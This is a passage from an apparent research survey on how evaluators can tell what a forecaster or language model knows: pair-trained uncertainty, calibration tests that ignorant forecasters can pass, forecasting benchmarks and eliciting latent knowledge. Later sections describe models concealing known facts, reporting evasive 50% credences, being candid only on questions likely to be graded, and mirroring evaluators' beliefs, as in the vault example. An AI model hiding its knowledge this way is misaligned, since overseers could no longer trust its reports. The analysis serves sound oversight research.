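In *Experts Don't Cheat*, Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) turned this into a training method. They collect two independent answers to each question, for example from two randomly chosen annotators, and train a model to predict both, letting it see the first answer when it predicts the second. They compare the model to a student looking at someone else's answer. A student who knows the subject gains nothing by looking, so the amount the model gains shows how much it doesn't know.

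After training, the method no longer needs a second real answer. The model proposes an answer *y*, and the program scores it twice, once as a first answer and once as a second answer following an identical first one. If the two probabilities are *p*(*y*) and *p*(*y*|*y*), the measure of cheating is

*V* = *p*(*y*) × (*p*(*y*|*y*) − *p*(*y*)).

*V* is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25 for an unknown fact and 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0 for a fair coin.

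Johnson and colleagues proved that if a model is calibrated on pairs, *V* equals the average squared distance between its probability and the true one, across all the questions the model treats alike. Suppose such a model gives a set of coins a 50% chance of heads, with *V* no higher than 0.0005. Then at least 95% of those coins must have a true chance of heads between 40% and 60%.

A second measure is the ratio *C* = *p*(*y*)/*p*(*y*|*y*), where *p*(*y*|*y*) is the model's probability for *y* after it has seen *y* as an answer once. *C* is 1 when the model's original probability for *y* is exactly right, and lower when seeing *y* would have helped. For a calibrated model, the share of answers that the true source would never give is at most 1 minus the average of *C*. An evaluator could therefore limit such answers to 5% by accepting only answers with *C* above 0.95.

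This limit doesn't stop a model from presenting a guess about a random outcome as knowledge. A fair coin sometimes lands heads, so *C* is 1 for the answer "heads" and the method accepts it. An evaluator who wants the model to report the 50% chance also has to check *p*(*y*).

The guarantees depend on the model being calibrated on pairs, and real models are only roughly calibrated. For yes-or-no questions, Johnson and colleagues show how to correct a poorly calibrated model with a separate set of paired answers. The corrected error ranges hold for most randomly chosen questions and require no assumptions about the source, but they may stay wide no matter how many pairs someone collects.

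### Photographs, digits of pi and a frozen lake

The first test used CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs, each labeled by at least fifty people. The models had to predict what fraction of people would choose each label and how large their own squared errors would be. In a harder version, the researchers scrambled the middle of each picture and added extra labels.

| Method | Predicted and actual error, ordinary task | Predicted and actual error, harder task |
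|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014, 0.053 | 0.014, 0.148 |
| Pair training, ordinary network | 0.052, 0.068 | 0.134, 0.154 |
| Pair training, network built to notice unfamiliar inputs | 0.054, 0.052 | 0.153, 0.150 |

The ensemble's actual error nearly tripled on the harder task, but its members' predictions still agreed, so its predicted error didn't change. The networks trained on pairs predicted most of the increase.

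In the second test, a small language model learned to respond to requests such as "Tell me about digit 24 of π" with any true statement, for example that the digit is even or how it is spelled. Having several right answers doesn't distort *C*, because the choice of wording lowers *p*(*y*) and *p*(*y*|*y*) equally. It did distort the uncertainty scores in *Why Don't You Know?*.

The model had learned that digit 236 is an eight, and most of its true statements about it had a *C* close to 1. For digit 2,506, which it hadn't learned, "That's an even number" scored 0.53, close to the one-in-two chance that a guess would be right. Statements that the digit was six scored 0.25 to 0.29, although a guess would be right only one time in ten. Over the first 3,000 digits, false statements were generally slightly rarer than the limit allows. Filtering by *C* did at least as well as filtering by probability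 or by grouping answers with the same meaning. But a few garbled answers had scores in the thousands, because the model became much less likely to give them after seeing them. Johnson and colleagues therefore recommend rejecting scores far above 1 as well as those far below it.

The third test was a game in which a player can take a shortcut across a frozen lake, part of which is unsafe. A model learned from pairs of routes by experts who always knew where the unsafe patch was, but the model could see the patch only half the time. Ordinary imitation would have the model cross at random when the patch was hidden. With *C* required to be within 0.05 of 1, it went around the lake instead. This worked because the unsafe patch was the same for both routes in a pair, so the first route helped predict the second.

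### How many answers each question needs

Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, asked what more than two answers would add. In their example, a model looks at a large group of X-ray scans and gives each one a 50% chance of showing a broken bone that needs a cast. Every scan might be ambiguous, or half might clearly call for a cast and half clearly not. With one doctor's opinion per scan, the data would look the same in both cases. With two independent opinions per scan, the doctors would disagree about half of the ambiguous scans but none of the clear ones.

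A higher-order predictor reports a mixture of probabilities instead of a single one. For the ambiguous scans, the mixture would be all 50%, and for the clear ones it would be half 0% and half 100%. The predictor is higher-order calibrated if, among all cases that get the same report, the true probabilities have that mixture. Its estimate of aleatoric uncertainty then equals the average true aleatoric uncertainty of those cases. This guarantee needs no assumptions about the data, but it applies to the group, not to any particular scan.

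Two answers per question are enough if the measure of uncertainty is the Brier entropy, 4*p*(1 − *p*), because pairs reveal the average of *p* and the average of *p*². *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (2026) has a predictor report two numbers, a probability and a variance, and uses paired answers to calibrate both. But this may take many pairs. Under a bound proved by Ahdritz and colleagues, about 74,000 pairs for each group of cases are enough to estimate the Brier entropy to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. This is a worst-case figure, and practical tests need far fewer.

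Estimating entropy in bits requires more answers per question. Counting heads as "yes", a set of a hundred biased coins, half with an 85.4% chance of heads and half with a 14.6% chance, would give the same distribution of pairs and triples of answers as the hundred questions. But the average residual uncertainty is 0.5 bits for the questions and 0.6 bits for the coins. The two sets can be told apart only with at least four answers per question, when the first four are all "yes" 28.1% of the time for the questions and 26.6% for the coins.

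In an experiment on CIFAR-10H, Ahdritz and colleagues took a finished image classifier, sorted its predictions into 100 groups by label and confidence, and recorded how people's votes split within each group. The average error in its estimated aleatoric uncertainty fell as they used more votes per picture:

| Votes per picture | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 0.501 | 0.307 | 0.158 | 0.088 | 0.026 |

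An ensemble of eight networks had an error of 0.308, so two votes per picture did as well as training seven more networks. The classifier's accuracy was the same throughout, because the extra votes only change its uncertainty estimates. However, the experiment counts all disagreement between annotators as aleatoric. One picture whose uncertainty it classed as mostly aleatoric shows a person holding a cat and doesn't look ambiguous, although the annotators disagreed about it.

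### Putting the first answer in a prompt

Training on pairs requires control over a model's training. An evaluator who can only send prompts could instead tell the model that someone gave a certain answer, then ask the question again. *To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) proposed a method of this kind, called iterative prompting, which adds the model's earlier answers to the next prompt. If the model has learned several correct answers, seeing one shouldn't stop it from giving the others. If it is guessing, the answer in the prompt should become more likely.

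Ahdritz and colleagues tested a similar idea, which they called the in-context learning test, in their study of probes. To check first that a language model could behave in the way the test requires, they trained a small one on made-up questions with one-bit answers. The first bit of each question showed its type. For one type, the researchers picked each question's answer at random once and then kept it, so a model could memorise it. For the other type, they picked a new random answer every time.

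They then took one question of each type on which the trained model was split about evenly, and showed the model each question with an answer attached. It adopted the attached answer on the question with a fixed answer, even when the attached answer was wrong, but its prediction on the question with a changing answer stayed the same.

For real text, the test has four steps:

1. Take a passage that stops at a word the model is unsure about, and list the model's most likely next tokens.
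2. For each of these, write a prompt containing the passage with that token added, followed by the original passage again. Put a marker for the start of a new document before each copy.
3. Measure the entropy of the model's prediction at the end of each prompt.
4. Take the lowest of these entropies. If it is low, at least one of the hints made the model much more certain, which suggests that its uncertainty was epistemic.

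The labels came from a larger model's confidence, as they did for the probes.

| Model tested, and model that supplied the labels | AUC, ordinary entropy | AUC, in-context learning test |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B, 30B | 0.52 to 0.56 | 0.71 |
| LLaMA 7B, 65B | 0.54 to 0.56 | 0.68 to 0.70 |
| LLaMA 30B, 65B | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Pythia (three sizes), 12B | 0.54 to 0.60 | 0.53 to 0.54 |

The test needs no training, but its scores are well below the 0.93 and 0.94 that linear probes reached with labels from the same large models. It also did worse on the larger LLaMA model, a discouraging sign for evaluating more capable systems. It failed on Pythia because Pythia models tend to repeat whatever is in the prompt, whether or not it gives them new information.

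The document markers were essential. In one comparison, the score was 0.68 with the usual marker, 0.62 with an end-of-document marker, and 0.56 with none. The marker may make the hint look like an independent answer, which would explain the difference. A second document about the same battle will probably give the same date, but two documents that both contain "Sweden has beautiful" may well continue differently. Without a marker, the prompt looks like one document repeating itself, so copying is a good prediction for almost any text. Pythia's training data marked only the ends of documents, and Ahdritz and colleagues suspect this is related to its failure.

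### Suggestible models

A model may also change its answer because it tends to go along with whatever the prompt suggests. When Ahdritz and colleagues replaced the likely hints with ten random tokens, the test still scored 0.61, compared with 0.68 for the usual version. So part of the score seems to come from how readily the model copies any hints at that point in the text, even implausible ones.

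A prompt can change a model's answer even when it contains no evidence. *Understanding the Effects of Iterative Prompting on Truthfulness* (2024) reports that when researchers repeatedly asked a language model "Are you sure?", it changed from a right answer to a wrong one about 32.5% of the time, and from wrong to right only about 12.5% of the time. It often began by apologising for an error it hadn't made. An evaluator who took every changed answer as a sign of ignorance would have concluded that the model didn't know many things it had just answered correctly.

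Training on pairs of real answers to the same question reduces a model's tendency to copy the answer it is shown, because a model that copies too readily gets a worse score whenever the two answers differ. Prompting alone doesn't correct for copying, so an evaluator should first try the prompts on questions the model is known to answer reliably. If wrong hints change those answers too, the evaluator can't use the test to identify ignorance in that model.

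### When the second answer isn't independent

These methods need at least two independent answers from the same source, but many questions have only one, such as whether a particular patient will recover or whether a bridge will last the next ten years. Copying the single answer to make a pair doesn't work, because the copies always match, so even a coin toss looks like a fixed fact. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) proves that a model trained on such pairs learns only its total uncertainty and can't split it into ignorance and unpredictability.

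Asking one expert twice has almost the same effect, since the expert will probably remember the first verdict. Asking two experts helps only if their errors are independent. Suppose doctors in general are evenly split on an ambiguous scan, but the two who look at it trained at the same hospital and learned the same rule of thumb. They will always agree, so the covariance will be 0.25, as though the scan had a clear answer. If their verdicts had a correlation of only 0.3, the covariance would still be 0.075, whereas independent verdicts would give zero.

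*Counterfactual Inference of Second Opinions* (2022) uses this kind of dependence by sorting experts into groups whose members tend to make similar predictions, so that one member's opinion helps predict another's. Someone collecting pairs could instead use such groups to reduce the dependence, by always choosing two experts from different groups.

Independent errors cause the opposite mistake. Suppose the answers to a set of questions are fixed and evenly split between yes and no, but each grader independently gets 20% of them wrong. Two graders then both answer "yes" 34% of the time. The covariance is 0.09, instead of the 0.25 it would be without errors, so most of the uncertainty looks like chance. If the graders only guess, the covariance is zero and the facts look exactly like coin tosses. This seriously limits evaluators who want to judge a model that knows more than people do, because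 human graders can't supply informative pairs of answers on the questions where evaluators most need them.

Someone also has to decide what counts as asking the same question again. Two people who look at a coin that has already landed under a hand will give the same answer, so the outcome counts as a fixed fact, but it counts as chance if the second answer comes from a new toss. In the frozen lake game, the unsafe patch's location could be learned only because the researchers kept it in the same place for both routes. If they had moved it between the two, seeing the first route would not have helped predict the second.

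### Whose ignorance the test measures

A pair test measures what the predictor doesn't know, so its result depends on whether the predictor is the evaluator or the judged model. Suppose first that a weak model stands in for the evaluator and has only the evaluator's information. A high covariance then shows that there is a fixed answer the evaluator doesn't know. That is a reason to ask the judged model, but the judged model may not know it either. For example, a stranger's birthday gives a high covariance even if no model has ever seen the date.

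The judged model could supply as many repeated answers as the evaluator wants. In their work on higher-order calibration, Ahdritz and colleagues mention a large model that teaches a smaller one as a good source of such answers. But the test would then measure how much the evaluator could learn about what the model will answer, and the model's answers may be wrong.

If the predictor is the judged model, a high covariance instead means that the model itself lacks the answer, so the evaluator should accept "I can't tell" from it and try another source or a later model. The evaluator should also accept a report of 50% with a covariance of zero, although the model's predictions then imply that there is nothing more to find.

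An evaluator could apply this to the hundred questions without knowing any answers, by asking each question once with the hint "yes" and once with the hint "no". If a model reports its credences candidly and isn't too suggestible, its credence would stay near 0% or 100% on facts it has learned and at 50% on the coin tosses, whichever hint it is given. On facts it hasn't learned, its credence would move toward the hint. The evaluator could then press for a definite answer wherever the model's wording was hedged but its credence stayed near 0% or 100% with both hints.

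The procedure depends on the model reporting its credences honestly. An evaluation simulator would respond to each hint as the evaluator would, so the results would reflect the evaluator's ignorance, not the model's. A model that was hiding a fact could report 50% and then follow whichever hint it saw, as an ignorant model would.

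## What resolved outcomes reveal about a forecaster's knowledge

Hints and follow-up questions test a model's credences only if the model reports them candidly. For many questions, such as whether a coin will land heads or a bridge will collapse, an evaluator can instead wait for the outcome and grade the model's credence against it.

Suppose all hundred questions resolve, and half of the coin tosses come out "yes". A model that reported its true credences has a Brier loss of 0 on each fact and 0.25 on each toss, for an average of 0.125, while one that reported 50% throughout averages 0.25. Both are calibrated, because "yes" came out as often as each of their forecasts implied.

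Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, explain the difference by sorting forecasts into bins, one for each number the forecaster uses. Let *w* be the share of questions in a bin, *f* the forecast and *o* the fraction of those questions that came out yes. The Brier score is then the sum over all bins of

*w*(*f* − *o*)² + *w* *o*(1 − *o*).

The first term is the calibration error. The other measures how mixed the outcomes in each bin are, and it splits further. If *ō* is the fraction of yes answers over all questions, it adds up to *ō*(1 − *ō*) minus the sum of *w*(*o* − *ō*)². So

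Brier score = calibration error − resolution + base uncertainty.

Base uncertainty, *ō*(1 − *ō*), depends only on the questions. Resolution, the sum of *w*(*o* − *ō*)², measures how well the forecaster separated the questions that resolved yes from those that resolved no.

| Forecaster | Calibration error | Resolution | Base uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports its true credences | 0 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
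| Reports 50% throughout | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Knows the facts, bluffs on the tosses | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The bluffing model gives 0% or 100% at random for each toss. It knows fifty facts, but its total is no better than that of a model that knows nothing, and only the resolution column shows the difference.

Foster and Hart also show that an evaluator can repair poor calibration without understanding the subject. The evaluator replaces each forecast with the frequency at which events occurred when the forecaster gave that number before. In the long run, this lowers the Brier score by at least the calibration error. The bluffer's "100%" would become 75%, and the bluffer's score would fall to 0.1875. It couldn't fall to 0.125, because replacing the forecasts doesn't separate the facts from the tosses within a bin.

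Resolution is a fair measure of knowledge only when each bin holds many questions. A forecaster who reported 50.01%, 50.02% and so on would have one question per bin and so would get perfect resolution by accident, though a calibration error of about 0.25 would cancel it out.

Base uncertainty also makes scores from different sets of questions hard to compare. If only 5% of events happen, a forecaster who always says 5% has a Brier score of 0.0475 and no resolution. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) therefore compares each score with what the base rate alone would achieve. It tests models on 3,000 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket.

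### How to be calibrated without knowing anything

The ignorant model is calibrated on the hundred questions because it happens to start with the correct base rate of 50% yes answers. Calibration looks harder to fake when nobody knows the base rate in advance.

Pomatto's *Calibration and Approachability* describes the standard calibration test. A forecaster announces a chance of rain every day. The tester divides the range from 0 to 1 into narrow intervals and checks that, on the days when the forecast fell in a given interval, it rained about as often as forecast. Dawid proved in 1982 that a forecaster who knows the true probabilities passes with probability 1 in the long run, whatever process governs the weather. So the tester doesn't need a theory of the weather to avoid failing a real expert.

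Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster who knows nothing can pass a calibration test on every possible sequence of wet and dry days. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) illustrates the idea with a weaker test, which compares only the average forecast with the overall frequency of rain. The forecaster keeps a running total of forecasts minus outcomes, and announces 100% when the total is negative, 0% when it is positive and 50% when it is zero. The total always stays within one half of zero, so after 1,000 days the average forecast is within 0.0005 of the frequency, even though most of the individual forecasts may have been absurd.

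A calibration test is stricter because each forecast has to match its own frequency. Pomatto gives Foster and Vohra's method for a version in which the forecaster uses only 25% and 75%. It should rain on at most half of the 25% days and at least half of the 75% days. Each morning the forecaster works out two errors:

- *e* is the amount by which the frequency of rain on 25% days exceeds one half, multiplied by the share of days with that forecast.
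- *d* is the amount by which the frequency on 75% days falls short of one half, multiplied by the share of days with that forecast.

If *d* isn't positive, the forecaster says 75%. If *e* isn't positive, they say 25%. If both are positive, they say 25% with probability *d*/(*d* + *e*) and 75% otherwise, which favours the forecast with the smaller error. With these odds, whether or not it rains, the expected effects on the two errors cancel once each is weighted by the size of the error. Because the errors are averages over more and more days, they shrink towards zero.

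The forecaster has to randomise. Any fixed rule fails on the sequence in which it rains exactly when the rule says 25%.

### Why a better test doesn't help

It is natural to blame calibration and look for a stronger test. Sandroni showed in 2003 that no finite test will do, given four premises:

1. The tester knows nothing about the law that governs the outcomes, meaning the probability of every possible sequence.
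2. The test reaches a verdict after finitely many outcomes.
3. Someone who knows the law and reports it passes with a probability of at least 1 − ε, whatever the law is.
4. The forecaster knows the test and may choose at random what to report.

Then, for any δ > 0, a forecaster who knows nothing about the law can randomise their forecasts so that they pass with probability at least 1 − ε − δ on every sequence.

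The proof treats the test as a game. Nature picks a law, the forecaster picks a theory to report, and the forecaster's payoff is the chance of passing. If Nature had to reveal its law first, the forecaster would report that law and pass with probability at least 1 − ε. By the minimax theorem, a player who can randomise does no worse by committing first. So the forecaster has a single random choice of theory that does almost as well against every law. Each sequence has a law that makes it certain, so the guarantee also holds for every individual sequence.

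In one of Pomatto's examples, a forecaster passes a test if their theory gave the observed sequence a higher probability than a rival theory did. If the rival theory is that a coin tossed ten times is fair, the forecaster can pick one of the 1,024 possible sequences at random, declare it impossible and give each of the others a probability of 1/1,023. The fair-coin theory gives each sequence 1/1,024, so the forecaster is almost certain to pass, failing only if the excluded sequence occurs. Their advantage when they pass is only 0.0014 bits.

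The Brier score ranks the honest model, at 0.125, above the ignorant one, at 0.25, but a ranking doesn't show whether either model is an expert. To decide that, the evaluator needs a pass mark. Any mark below 0.25 could fail a perfect expert whose questions were all about fair coins, while a mark of 0.25 would pass anyone who always says 50%. The evaluator can't set the mark correctly without knowing how predictable the questions are, which is what they wanted to find out.

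### Ways round the theorem

Every way around Sandroni's result changes one of its assumptions. An evaluator who can rule out some laws in advance may be able to fail an ignorant forecaster. For example, an evaluator who knows that every question has a fixed answer an expert would know, as in an ordinary exam, can fail anyone who says 50%, because no expert would. This approach doesn't help with the hundred questions, because the evaluator would already need to know which fifty are facts.

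Many restrictions don't help. *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories* (Sandroni and Shmaya, 2013) considers sequences whose order doesn't matter, such as repeated tosses of one coin with an unknown bias. An ignorant forecaster can still pass any finite test that a true expert would pass, though the paper constructs an infinite test that distinguishes the two. The minimax argument still applies because a mixture of two permitted laws is itself permitted. In the exam, by contrast, an equal mixture of "certainly yes" and "certainly no" is a 50% forecast, which the restriction forbids.

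Olszewski and Sandroni proved that an ignorant forecaster can pass any test based only on the observed outcomes and the forecasts made along the way, provided the test rarely fails a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. A harder test requires the forecaster to state a complete theory at the start, including what they would predict after every possible history, even those that never occur.

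Pomatto's version concerns swans. For every theory, there is some number *n* such that the theory gives a probability below ε to the first *n* swans being white and a later one black. The tester works out *n* from the theory and rejects the theory if this happens, so the chance of rejecting the true law is below ε. But if the first black swan comes late enough, the tester will reject nearly every theory that an ignorant forecaster might have picked at random.

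*A Nonmanipulable Test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) constructs a test that every ignorant strategy fails on a large set of outcome sequences. The set is large in a topological sense, which doesn't make those sequences likely, so the outcomes that would expose an ignorant forecaster may never occur. For any finite list of probability laws that might generate the outcomes, an ignorant forecaster can still find a strategy that will probably pass under all of them. An evaluator can easily ask a language model for thousands of hypothetical forecasts, but these results don't establish how many would be enough.

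### Setting forecasters against each other

An evaluator with two forecasters can look at the questions where they disagree. Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, call this cross-calibration. If one forecaster gives a 40% chance of rain and the other gives 30% on the same days, the frequency of rain on those days can't match both.

For 25 of the hundred questions, the honest model assigns a probability of 100% and the ignorant model assigns 50%. All 25 resolve yes. The ignorant model passes a calibration test on its own but fails when the evaluator looks at these questions separately.

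Feinberg and Stewart proved that a true expert always passes this test, and that with a true expert present, an ignorant forecaster fails under all but a topologically small set of laws. Without a true expert, two or more ignorant forecasters can't all pass a stricter version together, except on a small set of sequences. But a true expert sometimes fails the stricter version, and ignorant forecasters can pass it if they coordinate their random choices, because they can then act as a single forecaster.

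Some contracts are designed to make ignorant forecasters exclude themselves. *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts* (Barreras and Riascos, 2016) describes one that pays each forecaster the amount by which their Brier score beats a rival's, plus a small bonus. Someone who knows the true probability can expect at least the bonus. Someone who knows nothing about a yes-or-no fact minimizes their worst-case loss by reporting 50%, but still loses 0.25 before the bonus if the rival knows the answer. A bonus of 0.1 would leave them with a net loss of 0.15, so they should refuse the contract.

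The contract works only if ignorant forecasters plan for the worst case and think the rival may know the truth. If both forecasters say 50%, both collect the bonus.

*Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2026) proves that, for a single forecaster, no contract acceptable to every expert will deter a charlatan if experts simply know more at the outset. Such a contract is possible if expertise is instead the ability to find things out. The paper's contract pays the forecaster a fee, asks which outcome they consider least likely, and penalizes them if that outcome occurs.

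In Whitmeyer and Zhang's example, one theory gives yes a 75% chance and another gives it 25%. Someone undecided between the theories has a 50% chance of paying the penalty. An expert can run a pilot study that points to the right theory three times in four, which lowers that chance to 37.5%. If the fee is 45 and the penalty 100, an undecided charlatan expects to lose 5, while the expert expects to gain 7.5 before the cost of the study. To set the fee and penalty, the evaluator has to know roughly how much experts can learn and what the research costs them. Even then, a charlatan who is wrongly confident in one theory will accept the contract, and Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that no contract can deter charlatans under every belief they might hold.

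Olszewski and Peski, in *The principal-agent approach to testing experts*, try to protect the client taking the advice rather than identify the real expert. Under their contract, the client dismisses anyone whose advice, after a grace period, has done worse on average than the decisions the client would have made alone. A sufficiently patient client then gets nearly the full benefit of a real expert and loses almost nothing to a false one. An evaluator could use a model safely under such a contract but would still not learn whether its reports of 50% left out relevant information.

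### Success proves more than failure

Accurate predictions can prove that a model has information about the outcomes. If it gets all fifty facts right, the evaluator can rule out luck, since coin-flip guessing would achieve that about once in 10¹⁵ attempts. But no score can prove that a model had no information beyond what its predictions showed.

A model that reveals 25 of the 50 facts it knows and assigns 50% to everything else is calibrated, with an average Brier loss of about 0.19. An honest model given 25 facts and 75 coin tosses would get the same score. The evaluator sees only the forecasts and outcomes, which are equally probable in both cases.

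A forecaster who scores 0.125 on the same questions shows that at least some of the 75 were predictable. If nobody does better than 0.19, the questions may be unpredictable, or every forecaster tried may lack the same facts or be hiding them. Scores can therefore lower an evaluator's estimate of the residual uncertainty, but they can't rule out that the true amount is lower still.

A better score from a second forecaster doesn't show that the first model was hiding something, because the second forecaster may have had other information. The suspicion is stronger if the second forecaster had the same information or less, for example if it was a smaller model trained on a subset of the same data.

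Incentives narrow the uncertainty for models that try to score well. Hiding 25 facts worsens a model's score by an average of 0.0625 per question, so training on resolved outcomes should discourage it. However, a model with a strong enough reason to hide a fact may accept the worse score, and a model that can guess which questions will be graded could be candid only on those. Incentives also affect effort. In Whitmeyer and Zhang's contract, raising the penalty gives the expert a reason to pay for a more expensive study. An evaluator could similarly repeat a set of questions with higher rewards or more computing time. A better score would show that the first attempt left something out, but the evaluator learns much less if the score doesn't improve.

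Independent models help when at least one has the missing information and reports it. Adding more models makes that more likely, but models trained on similar text may share the same gaps. Feinberg and Stewart also assume that forecasters don't coordinate, which is hard to guarantee for copies of one model because they may act alike without communicating.

### Worlds that can run twice

The real world runs only once, so nobody can observe the true probability of an event, but a simulation can run many times. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) stopped simulated worlds partway, gave 24 language models a written report on each, and asked what would happen next. They then replayed each world, usually 1,000 times, with different random numbers. The share of replays in which an event happened is close to its true probability *q*.

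Once they had *q*, they could score a forecast *f* by (*f* − *q*)², which leaves out the unavoidable loss *q*(1 − *q*). A score of zero would mean that the forecast could not be improved. A positive score is harder to interpret because the replays start from the simulator's complete state, while the models see only the report. Part of the score may come from details that the report omitted.

One comparison avoids this problem. In a simulated epidemic without vaccination, Lee and colleagues put the report's numbers into standard equations for the spread of disease. Only 7 of the 24 models beat the resulting forecast. The other 17 had enough information to at least match it but didn't. This is the clearest case of a second forecaster showing that the first could have done better, though it rests on only eight questions. Lee and colleagues also used the lowest reasoning setting wherever they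 could control it, so some models might have found the better forecast with more time.

In a strategy game, no model beat the base rate on 750 questions whose true probabilities lay between 5% and 95%. The best model had an average loss of 0.103, compared with 0.074 for the base rate. But the base rate came from the results of other games, which the models hadn't seen, so the gap may be due to missing information.

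Replays also reveal errors that would take a very long time to find in the real world. In a city-building game, Lee and colleagues asked 940 questions about rare events such as disasters. The average true probability was 1.5%, but the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%.

### Language models against people and markets

On standard questions about real events, AI forecasters have caught up with the best people. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) compares them with superforecasters, people chosen for their excellent records. A test of whether the leading system, from Cassi AI, and the superforecasters were equally accurate gave a p-value of 0.41, so the data were consistent with no difference. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a similar outcome on the forecasting platform Metaculus.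 Ten professional forecasters led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, which was not statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20.03 points.

The professionals' lead in 2025 showed that the questions were more predictable than the bots' forecasts suggested. Now that the two sides are level, comparing their scores no longer shows that either lacks knowledge the other has. Both may still fall short of what anyone could predict, and the Forecasting Research Institute treats the superforecasters' score as a reference point that AI may pass.

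People and models did not work independently on ForecastBench, which makes their agreement weaker evidence of a limit on predictability. About half of the benchmark's questions come from prediction markets and similar platforms. For these, the question set includes a recent market price, which the superforecasters also saw. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis with published code, compared 527 forecasters on these questions with the market price on the day forecasts were due. Of the 527, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests.

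That comparison is a little harsh, since the price supplied with the questions was ten days older. But Dominus estimates that 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries did no better than they would have by copying even the older price. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 50, ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9. So a model can have useful information in its prompt and still make a worse forecast than the information supports.

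The human baseline is also weak. The superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024, and by August 2026 only 57 of their market questions had resolved. *Not So Fast*, by the forecasting company Good Judgment, objects that AI systems are being compared with two-year-old human forecasts. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in this objection, but the Forecasting Research Institute gives the same caveat and planned a new round for autumn 2026. The Metaculus result doesn't have this problem, because its professionals were still competing. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) accepts that AI equals or beats top human forecasters on traditional questions and asks how far this holds for other kinds of question, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

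Some researchers avoid waiting for outcomes by testing models on events that have already happened, but a model may have already seen the answers. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) notes that a test can restrict what a model looks up but can't remove what it learned in training, so each question must be dated after the training cutoff. Lee and colleagues add that a competitive benchmark can't rely on the cutoffs that developers report. *AI forecasting in 2026* casts doubt on several earlier claims that models matched superforecasters, because the models may have seen the answers.

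A leaked answer produces real resolution, because the model has information about the outcome. But it would make a question that nobody could have answered beforehand look predictable to an evaluator, who might then press the model for firm answers to similar questions that are still open.

Live questions avoid leaks but produce evidence slowly, because they can take months to resolve and many are needed to detect a small advantage. *Foresight Arena* (2026) estimates that even a good forecaster will beat a well-calibrated market by only about 0.01 to 0.03 in Brier score. In Dominus's analysis, the superforecasters beat the market by 0.017 on their 57 questions, with a 95% interval from 0.002 to 0.035. If scores on other questions vary as much, an evaluator would need more than 300 resolved questions to detect an advantage of 0.01 reliably.

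## Honest confidence when the evaluator's verdict stands in for the truth

Some questions never get a confirmed answer. A company won't find out how a rejected job applicant would have performed, and historians may never learn who wrote an anonymous pamphlet. If a developer trains a model on questions like these, the only available label is the evaluator's verdict.

A proper scoring rule then rewards an honest credence about the verdict, not about the fact. If the model thinks the evaluator will say "yes" with probability *v*, a report of *r* has an expected Brier loss of

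(*r* − *v*)² + *v*(1 − *v*),

which is lowest when *r* = *v*. The model's credence in the fact doesn't appear in the formula.

The evaluator's credence is 50% on each of the hundred questions. Suppose the evaluator grades a report by averaging its loss over "yes" and "no", weighting each at 50%. A report of 50% then has a loss of 0.25, and a confident answer has a loss of 0.5 even if it is right.

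| What the model reports | Average loss with true answers as labels | Average loss with the evaluator's 50% credence |
|---|---|---|
| Its true credences | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| 50% throughout | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| The facts it knows, and bluffs on the tosses | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Honest reporting has the lowest loss when the labels are the true answers, but when the labels are the evaluator's credences, it has a higher loss than answering 50% to every question. Training on those credences would therefore teach the model to withhold the fifty facts.

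The distortion is milder if the evaluator is usually right. Suppose an evaluator's verdicts are correct 80% of the time and the errors are random. A model that is certain the answer is "yes" expects a "yes" verdict 80% of the time, so its best report is 80%. On a coin toss, its best report is still 50%. An evaluator who knew their own error rate could undo the shift by subtracting 20 percentage points from each report and dividing by 0.6, which turns 80% back into 100% and leaves 50% unchanged.

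No such correction works when the errors follow a pattern. In the vault example, the evaluators believe the diamond is safe whenever the footage looks good. A model that has detected a thief swapping the diamond gets the worst possible score for reporting it and a perfect score for reporting that the diamond is certainly there. It would give the same report if the diamond really were there, so the evaluators can't use the report to work out whether it is.

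An evaluator could look up the answers to a random sample of questions and grade only those, which would restore the incentive to be honest as long as the model couldn't guess which questions were in the sample. But people can rarely look up the answers they most need from a model.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano and colleagues posed this problem in 2021 as the task of training a model to report what it knows about events off camera. They worked on it as a game in which a "builder" proposes a training strategy and a "breaker" describes a case where that strategy would produce a dishonest model. The builder tries several richer sets of training questions, and the breaker finds a counterexample to each.

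The developer hopes for a direct translator, which turns the model's internal picture of the vault into answers. The breaker's usual alternative is the evaluation simulator. In *ARC's first technical report*, its announcement of the work, the Alignment Research Center says the core difficulty is mapping the AI's model of the world onto a person's. A system that predicts camera footage may have no single internal quantity that corresponds to "the diamond is in the vault", so a developer can't simply train it to report that quantity.

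One proposal that earned an honourable mention in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* uses pairs of imagined worlds with identical predicted footage. In one world the diamond is safe, and in the other someone has hacked the camera and stolen the diamond. An evaluation simulator must give the same answers in both worlds because it relies on the footage, so the proposal rewards a model whose answers depend on what is actually happening.

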